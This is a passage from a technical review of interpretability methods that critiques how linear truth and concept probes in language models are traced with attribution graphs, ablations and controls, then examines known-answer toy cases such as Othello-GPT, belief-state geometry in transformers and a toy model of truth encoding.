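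Truth directions also varied with the task. Those for arithmetic and for counting in longer lists emerged later than those for simple facts. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was available but along a different direction. Other probes transferred well. One trained on one-step sums averaged 0.96 on simple facts, their negations and pairs of facts.

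The wording of the prompt also changed the directions. Putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement produced new directions for the simpler factual tasks that were nearly perpendicular to the old ones in the early and middle layers, so components that contribute to one probe's score may contribute nothing to the other's.

These experiments read only the last token, and harder statements were also longer, so length may explain some of the differences between tasks. The four models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and larger models may have more uniform truth directions. The practical remedy is to trace probes at several layers and on several tasks, and to draw conclusions only where the traces agree.

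### Controls

The simplest control is to repeat the attribution with random vectors, perhaps 100 of them, each scaled so that its scores vary as much as the probe's. If a head ranks near the top for most of these vectors, it does so because it writes large outputs, and its rank for the probe is little evidence that it carries information about truth. For ablation, removing the same number of random components of the same kind gives a baseline for the damage.

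A stricter control keeps the training procedure but assigns "true" and "false" to the statements at random, then traces the resulting probe in the same way. This control matters most for small datasets, because a linear probe can fit them perfectly even when the labels are random. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so an unregularised linear probe can usually fit any labelling of up to 4,097 statements.

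Shuffling the labels also shows which directions a training method gives the most weight to when the labels carry no information. With n statements split evenly between the two random labels, the class means differ by about 2σ/√n along a direction with standard deviation σ. Shuffled difference-of-means probes therefore tend to give more weight to directions in which activations vary most. Covariance correction divides the difference by σ², which gives 2/(σ√n), so shuffled probes with this correction tend to give more weight to directions in which activations vary least. If the real probe's top components also rank highly for its shuffled counterparts, their rank may be due to the training method rather than the true labels.

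Comparing probes for the same concept, trained with different samples, penalty strengths and methods, can reveal which terms depend on an arbitrary choice of w. The +5 and −5 in the opening example would change from probe to probe, while a component that writes a stable truth signal should keep a similar term. However, probes trained on similar statements can all agree and still share the same fault.

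Prompts held out from both training and tracing can catch that fault if they differ enough from the training data. Researchers first settle on the probe and the list of important components, then repeat the attribution and the ablations on the new prompts without changing either. Poulis and colleagues trained early-layer probes that were nearly perfect on statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France". Testing them on more statements of that form would not have revealed the problem, but adding the word "not" did.

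## What did attribution graphs aimed at a truthfulness probe find?

Palit and colleagues built attribution graphs for probe scores, a method they call Concept-Targeted Attribution (CTA). They compared these graphs with ordinary next-token graphs in two small open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers). They concluded that a model represents a concept and chooses its next token through separate mechanisms. Their evidence is much weaker for truthfulness than for toxicity, and some of it follows from how they defined the feature sets they compared.

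### Four probes and a "belief point"

Palit and colleagues trained probes for four concepts at every layer. Each probe had 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples, a fifth of them held out for validation. These are the layers they chose to trace and the accuracies they reported there:

| Concept | Positive and negative examples | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Toxic sentences and detoxified versions | Layer 22, 90.0% | Layer 14, 90.9% |
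| Sentiment | Favourable and unfavourable film reviews | Layer 21, 80.1% | Layer 15, 63.0% |
| Reasoning | Questions that need several facts and questions that need one | Layer 15, 87.6% | Layer 9, 76.5% |
| Truthfulness | True and false statements | Layer 14, 88.2% | Layer 1, 55.2% |

The true and false statements came from datasets that Marks and Tegmark used in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). One dataset contains statements about which country a city is in, another contains translations of Spanish words, and the largest contains statements about varied facts, such as which language someone spoke.

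Palit and colleagues traced the difference of class means at the last token, scaled to length 1. They chose this direction because Marks and Tegmark had found that it influences a model's answers more than the direction from logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark learned both directions from statements about cities, then added each to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B while it judged false translations. The difference of means moved the model's answers 77% of the way to those it gave for true translations, compared with 13% for logistic regression. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the two directions had nearly equal effects, at 58% and 55%.

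However, the accuracies in the table are for a different direction from the one traced. To measure accuracy, Palit and colleagues corrected the difference of means for the covariance of the activations, within their 200 largest principal components. They disclose this, but they don't report the accuracy of the uncorrected direction they traced, which could be much lower. Suppose two entries of an activation each shift up by 1 when a statement is true and down by 1 when it is false. Suppose they also vary independently for other reasons, and that this variation is normally distributed with standard deviations of 0.5 and 5. The corrected direction puts almost all its weight on the less variable entry and is right about 98% of the time. The difference of means weights both entries equally and is right about 65% of the time. Tracing it would mostly explain variation in the noisier entry that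 is unrelated to truth.

Palit and colleagues traced the "belief point", the layer where the average score of the positive examples rises most steeply, and required accuracy there to be close to its peak. This layer is meant to be where the model is actively forming the concept. They did not simply choose the most accurate layer because a probe can still read information that the model computed many layers earlier.

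The measurement doesn't justify the name "belief point". If the average score rose from 10 to 20 for true statements and from 8 to 18 for false ones, the steep rise would count towards a belief point even though the gap stayed at 2. The norm of the residual stream also tends to grow with depth, which can raise scores without making true and false statements easier to separate. Palit and colleagues don't address either possibility.

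In Llama, the truthfulness probe is barely better than guessing. Tracing it can show which features affect the probe's direction, but that direction carries little information about truth, so the Llama experiment can't confirm the findings about truthfulness in Gemma.

### Removing features from the two graphs

For each prompt, Palit and colleagues built one graph for the probe score and another for the next token. They pruned each graph to the features that together accounted for 80% of the influence on its target. They then sorted the remaining features into those found only in the probe's graph, those found only in the output's graph, and those in both. They removed each set in turn and recorded the probe score and how often the most likely next token changed. In Gemma, the results were:

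| Features removed | Truthfulness score | Tokens changed | Toxicity score | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.87 | 0% | 102.52 | 0% |
| Probe's graph only | 29.84 | 25% | 41.28 | 0% |
| Output's graph only | 41.84 | 100% | 101.82 | 100% |
| Both graphs | 2.93 | 67% | 36.50 | 38% |

The toxicity results fit the idea of separate mechanisms quite well. Removing about 190 probe-only features cut the probe's score by 60% without changing any next tokens. Removing about 347 output-only features changed every next token but hardly affected the score. The sentiment results showed the same pattern.

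For truthfulness, removing about 168 probe-only features lowered the score by only 29% and changed a quarter of the tokens. Removing the about 190 shared features lowered the score by 93% and changed two thirds of the tokens. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is weaker here than for toxicity, and suggest that checking facts uses some of the same machinery as generating text. The difference may also come from depth, because the two probes read different layers (14 and 22).

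Summaries can omit this exception. In the talk *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, Jin and Harrasse (2026), one of whom co-wrote the paper, say that removing probe-only features changes roughly 0% of tokens. They conclude that "knowing and saying recruit causally separable circuits".

### How much of the separation is built in?

Palit and colleagues call their result a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology for two functions that can each be damaged without the other. They don't discuss the following problems with the experiment's design.

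The order of the layers guarantees part of the result. The truthfulness probe reads layer 14, but a graph for the next token normally includes features from all 26 layers. Features in the 11 layers after the probe can't affect its score, so they never appear in its graph. Any that influence the next token enough to survive pruning are counted as output-only, and removing them can't change the probe score. The paper doesn't break down the roughly 297 output-only features by layer. Only three layers come after the toxicity probe, so layer order affects its result less.

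Defining the sets to exclude each other also favours a separation. A feature counts as probe-only if it never appeared in the output's graph or was pruned from it, so its estimated influence on the next token was already small. If removing such features leaves the token unchanged, that confirms the estimates but is only weak evidence for a dedicated mechanism that represents concepts. A random direction in the residual stream might well give a similar result, because the features that affect it most would rarely be the ones that affect the next token most. Repeating the experiment with random directions would show how much of the separation is specific to concepts. The 25% for truthfulness is more informative, because removing features that should have mattered little to the output changed it quite often.

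The ablations also lack a comparison with random features. Removing about 300 active features might change the next token in most cases, no matter which features they are. *Decodability is Not Causality*, which studies a truth probe in the larger Gemma-2-9B, includes random feature sets of equal size for this reason.

The ablation results give one average score per condition, not separate averages for true and false statements. Part of the 41.87 may be the same for both, like the contribution of head A in the worked example, and removing features could lower that part without affecting how well the probe tells true from false. The reasoning probe's score was negative on all the test prompts, averaging −21.44, and removing probe-only features raised the average to −16.39. Palit and colleagues interpret the negative score as an absence of reasoning at the last token, but an offset common to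 both classes could also produce it. Measuring the gap between scores for true and false statements before and after each ablation would show whether the removed features help the truthfulness probe tell them apart.

The next token is also a poor measure of the model's judgement of a statement's truth. After a complete statement such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo.", the next token may just begin another sentence, so whether that token changes doesn't show whether the model's judgement has changed.

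The number of prompts behind the truthfulness figures is also unclear. The paper gives 50 per concept for these experiments, but 50 yes-or-no outcomes can't produce rates of 25% or 67%.

In Llama, the truthfulness result doesn't show a double dissociation. Removing the 11 or so probe-only features lowered the score of 0.11 by just 0.001, whereas removing about 359 output-only features lowered it by 0.020. Palit and colleagues attribute the missing effect to a weak probe at that layer. The toxicity separation did replicate in Llama, where removing probe-only features lowered the score from 0.43 to −0.10 and changed no tokens. However, removing the shared features raised the toxicity score to 0.67, so a feature in a probe's graph doesn't necessarily raise the score.

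### What do the truthfulness features respond to?

Palit and colleagues also looked for the features that best predicted a prompt's score. They took 100 prompts per concept and recorded which of 100 highly active features were present in each graph. They fitted a linear regression on these features to predict how far each prompt's score was from the threshold between the classes. The rank correlation between predicted and actual values peaked at 0.66 for truthfulness, in layer 12, and reached 0.86 for toxicity.

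The paper describes several of the most predictive truthfulness features, but its descriptions don't always agree with its captions for the text that activated them:

| Feature | Description in the discussion | Description in the captions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, no. 2578 | Names of cities, countries and regions | Place names |
| Layer 9, no. 14198 | Newswire-style claims, especially about institutions | Names of cities |
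| Layer 1, no. 3007 | Personal names and academic institutions; elsewhere, attributed claims in an encyclopaedic style | French names and French text |
| Layer 9, no. 15693 | Cues for attributed factual claims | Common English function words |

Palit and colleagues call feature 2578 a detector of falsehood and suggest that it is sensitive to mismatches between places. But a feature that responds to place names in general could not detect false statements about cities, because place names alone reveal almost nothing about whether one of Marks and Tegmark's statements is true. They wrote one true and one false statement for each city, and chose the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so that statements ending in "China", for instance, would not be disproportionately true.

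There are at least two other explanations for the feature's predictive power. Place names may appear more often in false statements in the rest of the training data, where Marks and Tegmark describe no such balancing. Or the probe score may depend on topic as well as truth. The regression predicts the probe score, not the truth label, so a feature that lowered the score of every statement about places, true or false, would also look like a detector of falsehood.

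The graph doesn't rule out that the model compares the city with the country. Because CTA freezes attention, it would miss a comparison that depends on where heads attend, like the one Kamath and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Place-name features are consistent with either a probe that detects a factual match or one that detects a topic. A better test would be to compare the graphs for "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." and "The city of Tokyo is in Peru.", and then trace the attention scores.

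The other three features look more like cues to a kind of text, and none behaves like a general signal that is present whenever a statement is true. Palit and colleagues call feature 3007 a "dataset-specific truth anchor". It appeared in 49 of the 100 prompts, while each layer-9 feature appeared in only 14 to 21.

The other probes also depend on features that are easier to explain by their datasets than by the concept. The two strongest toxicity features respond to insults and expletives. Palit and colleagues had paired sentences on the same topic so that the probe couldn't rely on topical keywords, but rewriting a toxic sentence usually removes its insults and expletives. One of the two features, number 4345 in layer 0, was also the most heavily weighted feature for sentiment. It appeared in 87 of 100 film reviews and was about equally active on favourable and unfavourable ones, so Palit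 and colleagues describe it there as a marker of film-review language. They describe the same feature so differently because they inspected it on two datasets. For reasoning, they highlight a feature that responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", which is a question format rather than a reasoning step.

A similar problem appeared when researchers tried to disprove descriptions of features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined 40 features in Gemma-2-9B that had separated reasoning text from other text and did not seem to depend on particular words. A language model tested alternative explanations for each and classified all 40 as confounds, 34 with high confidence. The truthfulness features in CTA have not been tested this way.

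Even a feature that responds to how well a city and a country go together may not represent truth. The probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 in the dataset of city statements and 0.95 in the dataset of translations. Marks and Tegmark also wrote negated versions, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", for which the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. Palit and colleagues did not include these negated sets, so their training data did little to make the probe distinguish truth from plausibility.

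### Do the graphs share a core?

The graphs varied from prompt to prompt, but Palit and colleagues found that the most predictive features recurred in many of them. These features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, and they interpret them as a stable core beneath many different circuits. But they chose these features from highly active ones, and a feature that appears in only one or two prompts can't do much to predict scores across 100. Selecting for activity and predictiveness therefore favours common features, so some of this difference would arise without a shared mechanism. A fairer baseline would be features that are equally active in the same prompts but don't predict the score.

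### Predicting a probe's accuracy from the shape of its graph

Palit and colleagues also asked whether the graphs differ between layers where a probe is accurate and layers where it isn't. They described each graph with 35 numbers, such as how many nodes it had, how densely they were connected and how strongly a few of them dominated. They averaged these numbers over 100 prompts for each combination of concept and layer, which gave about 100 data points. They then used a gradient-boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, to predict the probe's accuracy on combinations the model hadn't seen.

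In Gemma, the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.91, and the predictions explained 84% of the variance. Resampling the data gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.72 to 0.96, and none of 200 random shuffles of the accuracies came close to the real result. Linear regression reached a correlation of 0.65. For toxicity, graphs at layers where the probe was accurate had stronger connections and concentrated more of the influence in a few nodes. This resembles Popovič and Färber's finding that probes were more precise for relations that drew on fewer heads.

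The main weakness of this validation, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that neighbouring layers are not independent data points. The residual stream changes gradually, so accuracy at layer 14 is usually close to accuracy at layers 13 and 15. Neighbouring graphs are similar too: in the examples Palit and colleagues show, from the middle layers onwards, about 90% of the features found in either of two neighbouring graphs appear in both. Because they assigned layers to the training and test sets individually, the model could often predict a layer's accuracy from its neighbours in the training set. Shuffling the accuracies removes the similarity in accuracy between neighbours, so doing better than with shuffled accuracies doesn't show that the model learned anything more general.

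Depth may also explain more than the headline comparison suggests. A baseline that predicts the average accuracy of all four concepts at each layer had a correlation of only 0.08. But when Palit and colleagues first subtracted each concept's own average accuracy, the same baseline reached 0.59, compared with 0.925 for the full model, which uses graph shape.

Leaving an entire concept out of training is a stricter test. In Gemma, this gave correlations of 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning, which is good evidence that the pattern doesn't come only from recognising neighbouring layers of the same concept. The paper reports no such result for truthfulness or toxicity. In Llama, the correlations for left-out concepts ranged from −0.74 to 0.48. Llama's overall correlation was 0.81, but it fell to 0.34 after subtracting each concept's average, with a confidence interval that included zero.

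The pattern is also weak for truthfulness in particular. When Palit and colleagues compared five graph properties between accurate and inaccurate layers in Gemma, all five differed significantly for toxicity, but only density did for truthfulness. Each graph starts from a probe direction that they trained on labelled examples, so the method still needs a probe and labels, despite their suggestion that graph shape could be used instead of a probe to judge how well a model has encoded a concept.

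### Which conclusions survive?

Palit and colleagues acknowledge that a graph can't show what the transcoder misses, merges or represents through features with several meanings. They used a public transcoder for Gemma-2-2B that has about 2.5 million features, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). They don't report how much of the truthfulness score came from the transcoder's reconstruction errors. They also warn that a probe may capture style when style correlates with the labels, and that recording only whether a feature is present loses information about how active it was. They call for tests on more models and concepts, and for more detailed interventions.

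The ablations show that CTA can identify features that influence a probe score. The toxicity result is the most convincing, because removing a larger set of output-only features left the score almost unchanged and only three layers come after the probe. For truthfulness, the shared features accounted for most of the score, which the definitions of the sets did not guarantee. Of the four Gemma cases, truthfulness therefore gives the weakest evidence that knowing and saying use separate mechanisms.

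The experiments don't establish that the truthfulness features represent truth, or that they form the only circuit behind the score. Jin and Harrasse raise the second problem in their talk, noting that researchers can identify a circuit without knowing whether it is "the mechanism, or just a mechanism". They propose checking whether one can control a concept's circuit without disturbing other concepts that share its features. For truthfulness, this check would also need matched true and false statements, with and without "not", so that researchers could tell whether a change in the score merely reflects a change in topic or plausibility.

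## What do the circuits look like where a representation is well understood?

Palit and colleagues could not check their graphs against a known answer, because nobody knows how Gemma-2-2B represents truth. Small models trained on artificial data allow this check, because researchers know exactly what state is behind the data, such as the position on a game board, the hidden state of a random process or the truth of a pair of words. They can test whether a probe reads that state and whether a trace finds the computation that produces it.

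### A board read from a list of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 by 8 board. Players take turns placing a disc, which flips every line of the opponent's discs enclosed between it and another disc of the player's colour. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters that receives only a list of moves and predicts which moves are legal next. Its training games consisted of random legal moves, and the data included neither the rules nor any mention of a board. More than 99% of its predicted moves are legal.

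*Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that a nonlinear probe could read the contents of each square from the model's activations, but linear probes did poorly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg report that a linear probe classifying squares as black, white or empty reached at most 75% accuracy, compared with 62% for guessing the most common content of each square at each point in the game. When they relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, a linear probe reached 99% by layer 4 and 99.6% at best.

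The old labels failed because a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. To read its colour from this representation, a linear probe would need weights that change sign every turn, but its weights are fixed. A probe may therefore have low accuracy because the experimenter chose the wrong labels, even though the information is present. Poulis and colleagues found early-layer truth directions that pose a similar problem, because they reverse when a statement contains "not".

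The result holds for more than one architecture. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), the linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer version of the model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello. All seven learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that used no labels.

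Nanda and colleagues also checked that Othello-GPT uses the directions. They pushed the residual stream along the "mine" or "yours" direction to flip a disc, and counted how many predicted moves were wrong for the altered board. The push reduced the average from 2.72 errors to 0.10. Making an occupied square "empty" reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. They had to intervene at several layers to get these results, possibly because later components could still read the original board from what earlier layers had written.

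The "empty" direction is the easiest to trace. Discs never leave the board, so a square that started empty stays empty until someone plays there. A correct trace should therefore lead to components that copy past moves to the current position. Nanda and colleagues passed each move's embedding through the value and output matrices of the first-layer heads and compared the results with the "empty" direction for that square. The average cosine similarity for the best-matching head was −0.86, so the heads write "not empty" along the probe direction. A probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention layer and 98.9% immediately after it.

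They then used direct attribution with a comparison, projecting the heads' outputs onto the "empty" direction in games with and without a given move. Some heads attend only to one player's moves and some only to the other's, so the heads responsible depended on who had made the move, even though the probe's label is the same in both cases.

### Many local rules

Working out whose disc is on an occupied square is harder, because a single move can flip discs in several directions. A person would update the board after each move. Othello-GPT encodes which discs the latest move flipped, and a linear probe can read this with an F1 score of up to 97%. But as Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer can't apply such updates one after another, because it would need about as many layers as the game has moves.

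*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes a rule the model applies: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a single MLP neuron in layer 1 represents this rule.

The rule is only approximate, because it doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4. If they belonged to the player about to move and the opponent has a disc on D4, the opponent's new disc on A4 encloses them and the rule is right. If D4 is empty, nothing flips along that line and the rule is wrong, so other components have to correct it. The case study suggests that the model builds its board by adding up many rules of this kind, but doesn't test that hypothesis.

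Singh and colleagues looked for such rules by training a small decision tree for each MLP neuron to predict its activation from the contents of the squares, the last move and the discs that move flipped. In layer 5, trees with at most four successive questions explained over 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The remaining neurons may take part in computations that are more distributed or don't follow rules, or their rules may need more than four questions.

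To test the trees, they chose two patterns of discs for each square, either of which would make a move there legal. They then zeroed the neurons whose trees matched one of the patterns. For squares outside the central 4 by 4 area, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions that contained only that pattern, compared with 8% of positions that contained only the other. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but the probability usually stayed above a tenth of its original value without them, so the model must have other ways to recognise a legal move.

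However, most of these neurons use the board rather than compute it. The neurons that fit rules best are in layers 5 and 6, where the model computes legal moves. Singh and colleagues think the representation is more distributed in the earlier layers, which build the board. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* proposes that attention layers copy each square's colour from previous moves, and reports mild evidence against the theory of single-neuron rules. There is therefore good evidence that single neurons apply local rules to choose legal moves, but much less evidence that such neurons produce the board a probe reads.

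### Does the probe read one coherent world model?

Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, expected that many early circuits would together compute a single world model and that many late circuits would each use it. The evidence largely fits this. Moving an activation along the "mine" direction for a square changes the predicted moves as if the disc had changed color, whichever components wrote the signal. In this sense, the model has one representation of each square, but the local rules suggest that it doesn't have one procedure for applying the rules of Othello.

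High accuracy on single squares also doesn't guarantee a coherent board. If a probe were right about each of 64 squares 99.5% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get the whole board right only about 73% of the time (0.995⁶⁴). Real errors are probably not independent, so the actual rate can't be calculated from accuracy per square alone.

The model doesn't always need the whole board to find the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the probes got all the squares right, and this became more common towards the end. It still happened when Nanda and colleagues required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only those that make the legal moves possible. But changing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an intervention.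 Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several circuits for finding legal moves, one of which uses the board.

Suppose a trace of a truth probe finds that one set of neurons raises the score for "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and a different set raises it for "2 + 3 = 5". The model could still have a common representation of truth, since Othello-GPT also computes the same board direction in different ways. A better test is whether later layers respond in the same way to changes along w in both cases.

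### Belief states

A hidden Markov model is a random process with a hidden state. At each step, the state may change and the process emits a token, with probabilities that depend on the states. An observer who sees only the tokens can't be certain of the state, but can use Bayes's rule to calculate how probable each one is. The resulting list of probabilities is called a belief state. Let η be the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and let T⁽ᶻ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting token z. After seeing z,

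new belief = η T⁽ᶻ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ᶻ⁾).

"Belief" here means only a probability distribution. It does not imply that the model meets philosophical criteria for belief.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers to predict the next token of such processes. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief assigns a probability to each hidden state, and because the three probabilities add up to one, each belief is a point in a triangle. The beliefs that different sequences produce form a fractal inside this triangle. A linear regression from the model's 64-dimensional final residual stream to the three probabilities reproduced the fractal closely.

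A regression might force activations into a desired shape, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. When they fitted the regression to only 20% of the inputs, it still worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone did not produce it.

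Results from a second process show that the model can represent more than its next-token prediction. The process emits two random bits and then their exclusive or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. Distances between the beliefs decoded from the model matched distances between the true beliefs much better (R² = 0.95) than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). However, the regression failed on the final layer and succeeded only when it used all the layers together. The last layers can discard distinctions that aren't needed to predict the next token, so a probe at a single layer may miss part of what the model represents.

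### How attention adds up the evidence

Bayes's rule updates the belief one token at a time, while an attention head processes all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, showed how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 get round this. The head starts from the belief that is right before any token arrives and adds a separate correction for each token:

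constrained belief = π + Σ [P(current state | this token alone) − π],

where π is the starting belief and the sum runs over all tokens so far.

As a small example, suppose the process has three states, all equally likely at the start. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 2/3 and moves to each of the other two with probability 1/6, then emits a token. Each state emits one token with probability 0.6 (A for state 1, B for state 2 and C for state 3) and each of the other two with probability 0.2.

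After the token A, the belief is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so the correction for A is (+0.267, −0.133, −0.133). One step later, A is weaker evidence about the current state because the state may have changed. In Mess3, the correction shrinks at every step by a factor of 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to a particular other state. Here the factor is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. If the next token is B, the head therefore combines these terms:

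| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Correction for A, one step back | +0.133 | −0.067 | −0.067 |
| Correction for B, just seen | −0.133 | +0.267 | −0.133 |
| Constrained belief | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.133 |
| Exact belief | 0.304 | 0.522 | 0.174 |

Bayes's rule gives the exact belief by moving (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) forward one step to (0.467, 0.267, 0.267), multiplying these values by the probabilities of emitting B (0.2, 0.6 and 0.2), and dividing by the total, 0.307. The constrained belief is close but not exact, because each token's contribution is calculated as if it were the only token. The result may not even be a probability distribution. If each state emitted its favoured token with probability 0.8, two As in a row would give state 1 a value of 1.03.

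The trained models did nearly the same. The vectors that the head copied from the tokens formed three clusters, one per token, pointing towards the corners of the triangle. The attention weights depended mostly on distance and shrank by a factor of about 1 − 3x per step. Between attention and the MLP, the activations formed a fractal that matched the constrained beliefs when each state emitted its favoured token with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.6. Outside that range, the deviations grew. The MLP then warped this fractal into one that matched the exact beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues could not fully explain that last step, and their theory predicted the wrong sign for the token embeddings at the first two positions.

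Here the correct result of a trace is known. If a probe direction measures the probability of state 1 after attention, splitting its score by source token should give +0.133 for A and −0.133 for B, apart from a constant. The correction for B comes partly from the head and partly from B's own embedding, which is already in the residual stream at that position, so the head's term alone would give only part of it. If the same direction also measured the final belief correctly, the MLP would contribute −0.029, a small correction for having treated the tokens separately.

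If x is greater than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so a token that makes state 1 more likely now makes it less likely one step later and more likely again two steps later. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't reproduce this pattern, and models with one head predicted worse. Models with two heads used one for tokens an even number of steps back and the other for tokens an odd number of steps back, and the two heads' vectors pointed in opposite directions. In a direct attribution, one head could appear to cancel the other, although they carry evidence from different tokens.

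### Why a model might encode truth

The third case is a toy model of how truth is represented, built by Ravfogel and colleagues. It relies on the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, described in the opening section, that true statements cluster together in text, as do false ones. They tested this hypothesis on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had judged whether each event certainly happened or certainly didn't. Two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" 0.09% of the time, about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent.

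This is only indirect evidence for the hypothesis, because labels of this kind record how an article presents an event. An article that correctly reports that a strike did not happen contains a "false" event but no false statement.

In the toy data, every sequence has the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects, such as "France" and "Italy", and y and y′ are attributes, such as their capitals. Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, the generator makes the sequence true, so both attributes are correct. Otherwise, it draws both attributes at random. The sequences contain no clues of style or topic, so the only way to tell whether one is true is to know the facts.

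A model that detects a false first pair can avoid being overconfident about the second. If there are many possible attributes, knowing whether the sequence is true lowers the average loss on y′ by

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

This is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

### Comparing the expected attribute with the observed one

The simplest version of the model has one attention layer, no MLP and equal attention to all tokens so far. Every token has an input direction, which represents it in the sequence, and an output direction, which raises its logit. All these directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. After training, the head turns a subject x into the output direction of its correct attribute and subtracts x's input direction. It turns an attribute y into the input direction of the subject it belongs to, g⁻¹(y), and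 subtracts y's output direction. Adding these gives the comparison term:

−α₁ in(x) + α₂ in(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁ out(g(x)) − β₂ out(y),

where the coefficients are all positive. Suppose that they are all 1. For the true pair "France Paris", the term is

−in(France) + in(France) + out(Paris) − out(Paris) = 0.

Everything cancels because the expected attribute is the observed one and the observed attribute belongs to the observed subject. For the false pair "Italy Paris", it is

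−in(Italy) + in(France) + out(Rome) − out(Paris).

Nothing cancels, so the squared length is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. In general, the squared length is larger for a false pair than for a true one by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

A linear probe can't read this difference directly. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without normalisation, no linear separator can tell true pairs from false ones at the attribute y, whatever the coefficients. The proof uses two true pairs, "France Paris" and "Italy Rome", and the two false pairs made by swapping their attributes. The activations of the true pairs add up to the same vector as those of the false pairs, because both sets contain the same subjects and attributes. For any direction w, then,

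score(France Paris) + score(Italy Rome) = score(France Rome) + score(Italy Paris).

If both true pairs scored above a threshold and both false pairs below it, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible.

The same argument applies to any layer that only adds a term for the subject to a term for the attribute. Detecting whether the two match takes a nonlinear step. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the concordance heads that Kamath and colleagues found use attention scores for this step, which multiply features of the two tokens. An MLP could also provide it. The toy model has neither an MLP nor selective attention, so it uses normalisation.

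### How normalisation creates the signal

At y, the residual stream contains the attribute's embedding, a marker for the second position and the head's output. The first two are perpendicular and have length 1. The head averages over two tokens, so it adds half of the comparison term. This half has a squared length of 0 for the true pair and 1 for the false one. If the positional effects in the head's output have equal coefficients, they cancel, and the whole activation has a squared length of 2 for "France Paris" and 3 for "Italy Paris".

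Normalisation divides each activation by its length, which changes the component along the position marker from 1 to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for the true pair and to 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for the false one. A probe that reads only this component can therefore separate the pairs with any threshold between these values. Ravfogel and colleagues use this direction to prove that a separator exists with normalisation.

The model also uses this difference when it predicts the second attribute. A true first pair produces a shorter activation, so the logits are larger after normalisation and the prediction is more confident. After a false first pair, the logits are smaller, and the correct attributes of x and x′ tie for the highest logit. This does not require a separate component that reads a truth direction.

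Now consider tracing this probe. The attribute's embedding and the position marker are the same in both pairs, and only the head's output differs. A good attribution should therefore credit the head with the whole score difference of 0.13. The methods give very different answers:

| Method | Position marker | Attention head |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution, each activation divided by its own length | 0.13 | 0 |
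| Direct attribution, both divided by the same length | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient estimate, starting from the true pair | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient estimate, starting from the false pair | 0 | 0.19 |
| Patching the component and recomputing the length | 0 | 0.13 |

When each run's scale is frozen at its own value, direct attribution credits the position marker, even though its output didn't change. The head gets no credit because it doesn't write along w. Using a common scale removes the false credit but also removes the score difference. A gradient that accounts for the changing length still misses the head if it starts from the true pair, because a very small perpendicular addition has almost no effect on the length there. If the gradient starts from the false pair, it detects the head but overstates its effect by about half.

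This is an extreme case of the difficulty with frozen normalisation. Patching the head and recomputing the length helps here, but comparing a true pair with a false one, which exposed head A in the earlier worked example, doesn't.

### Two phases of training

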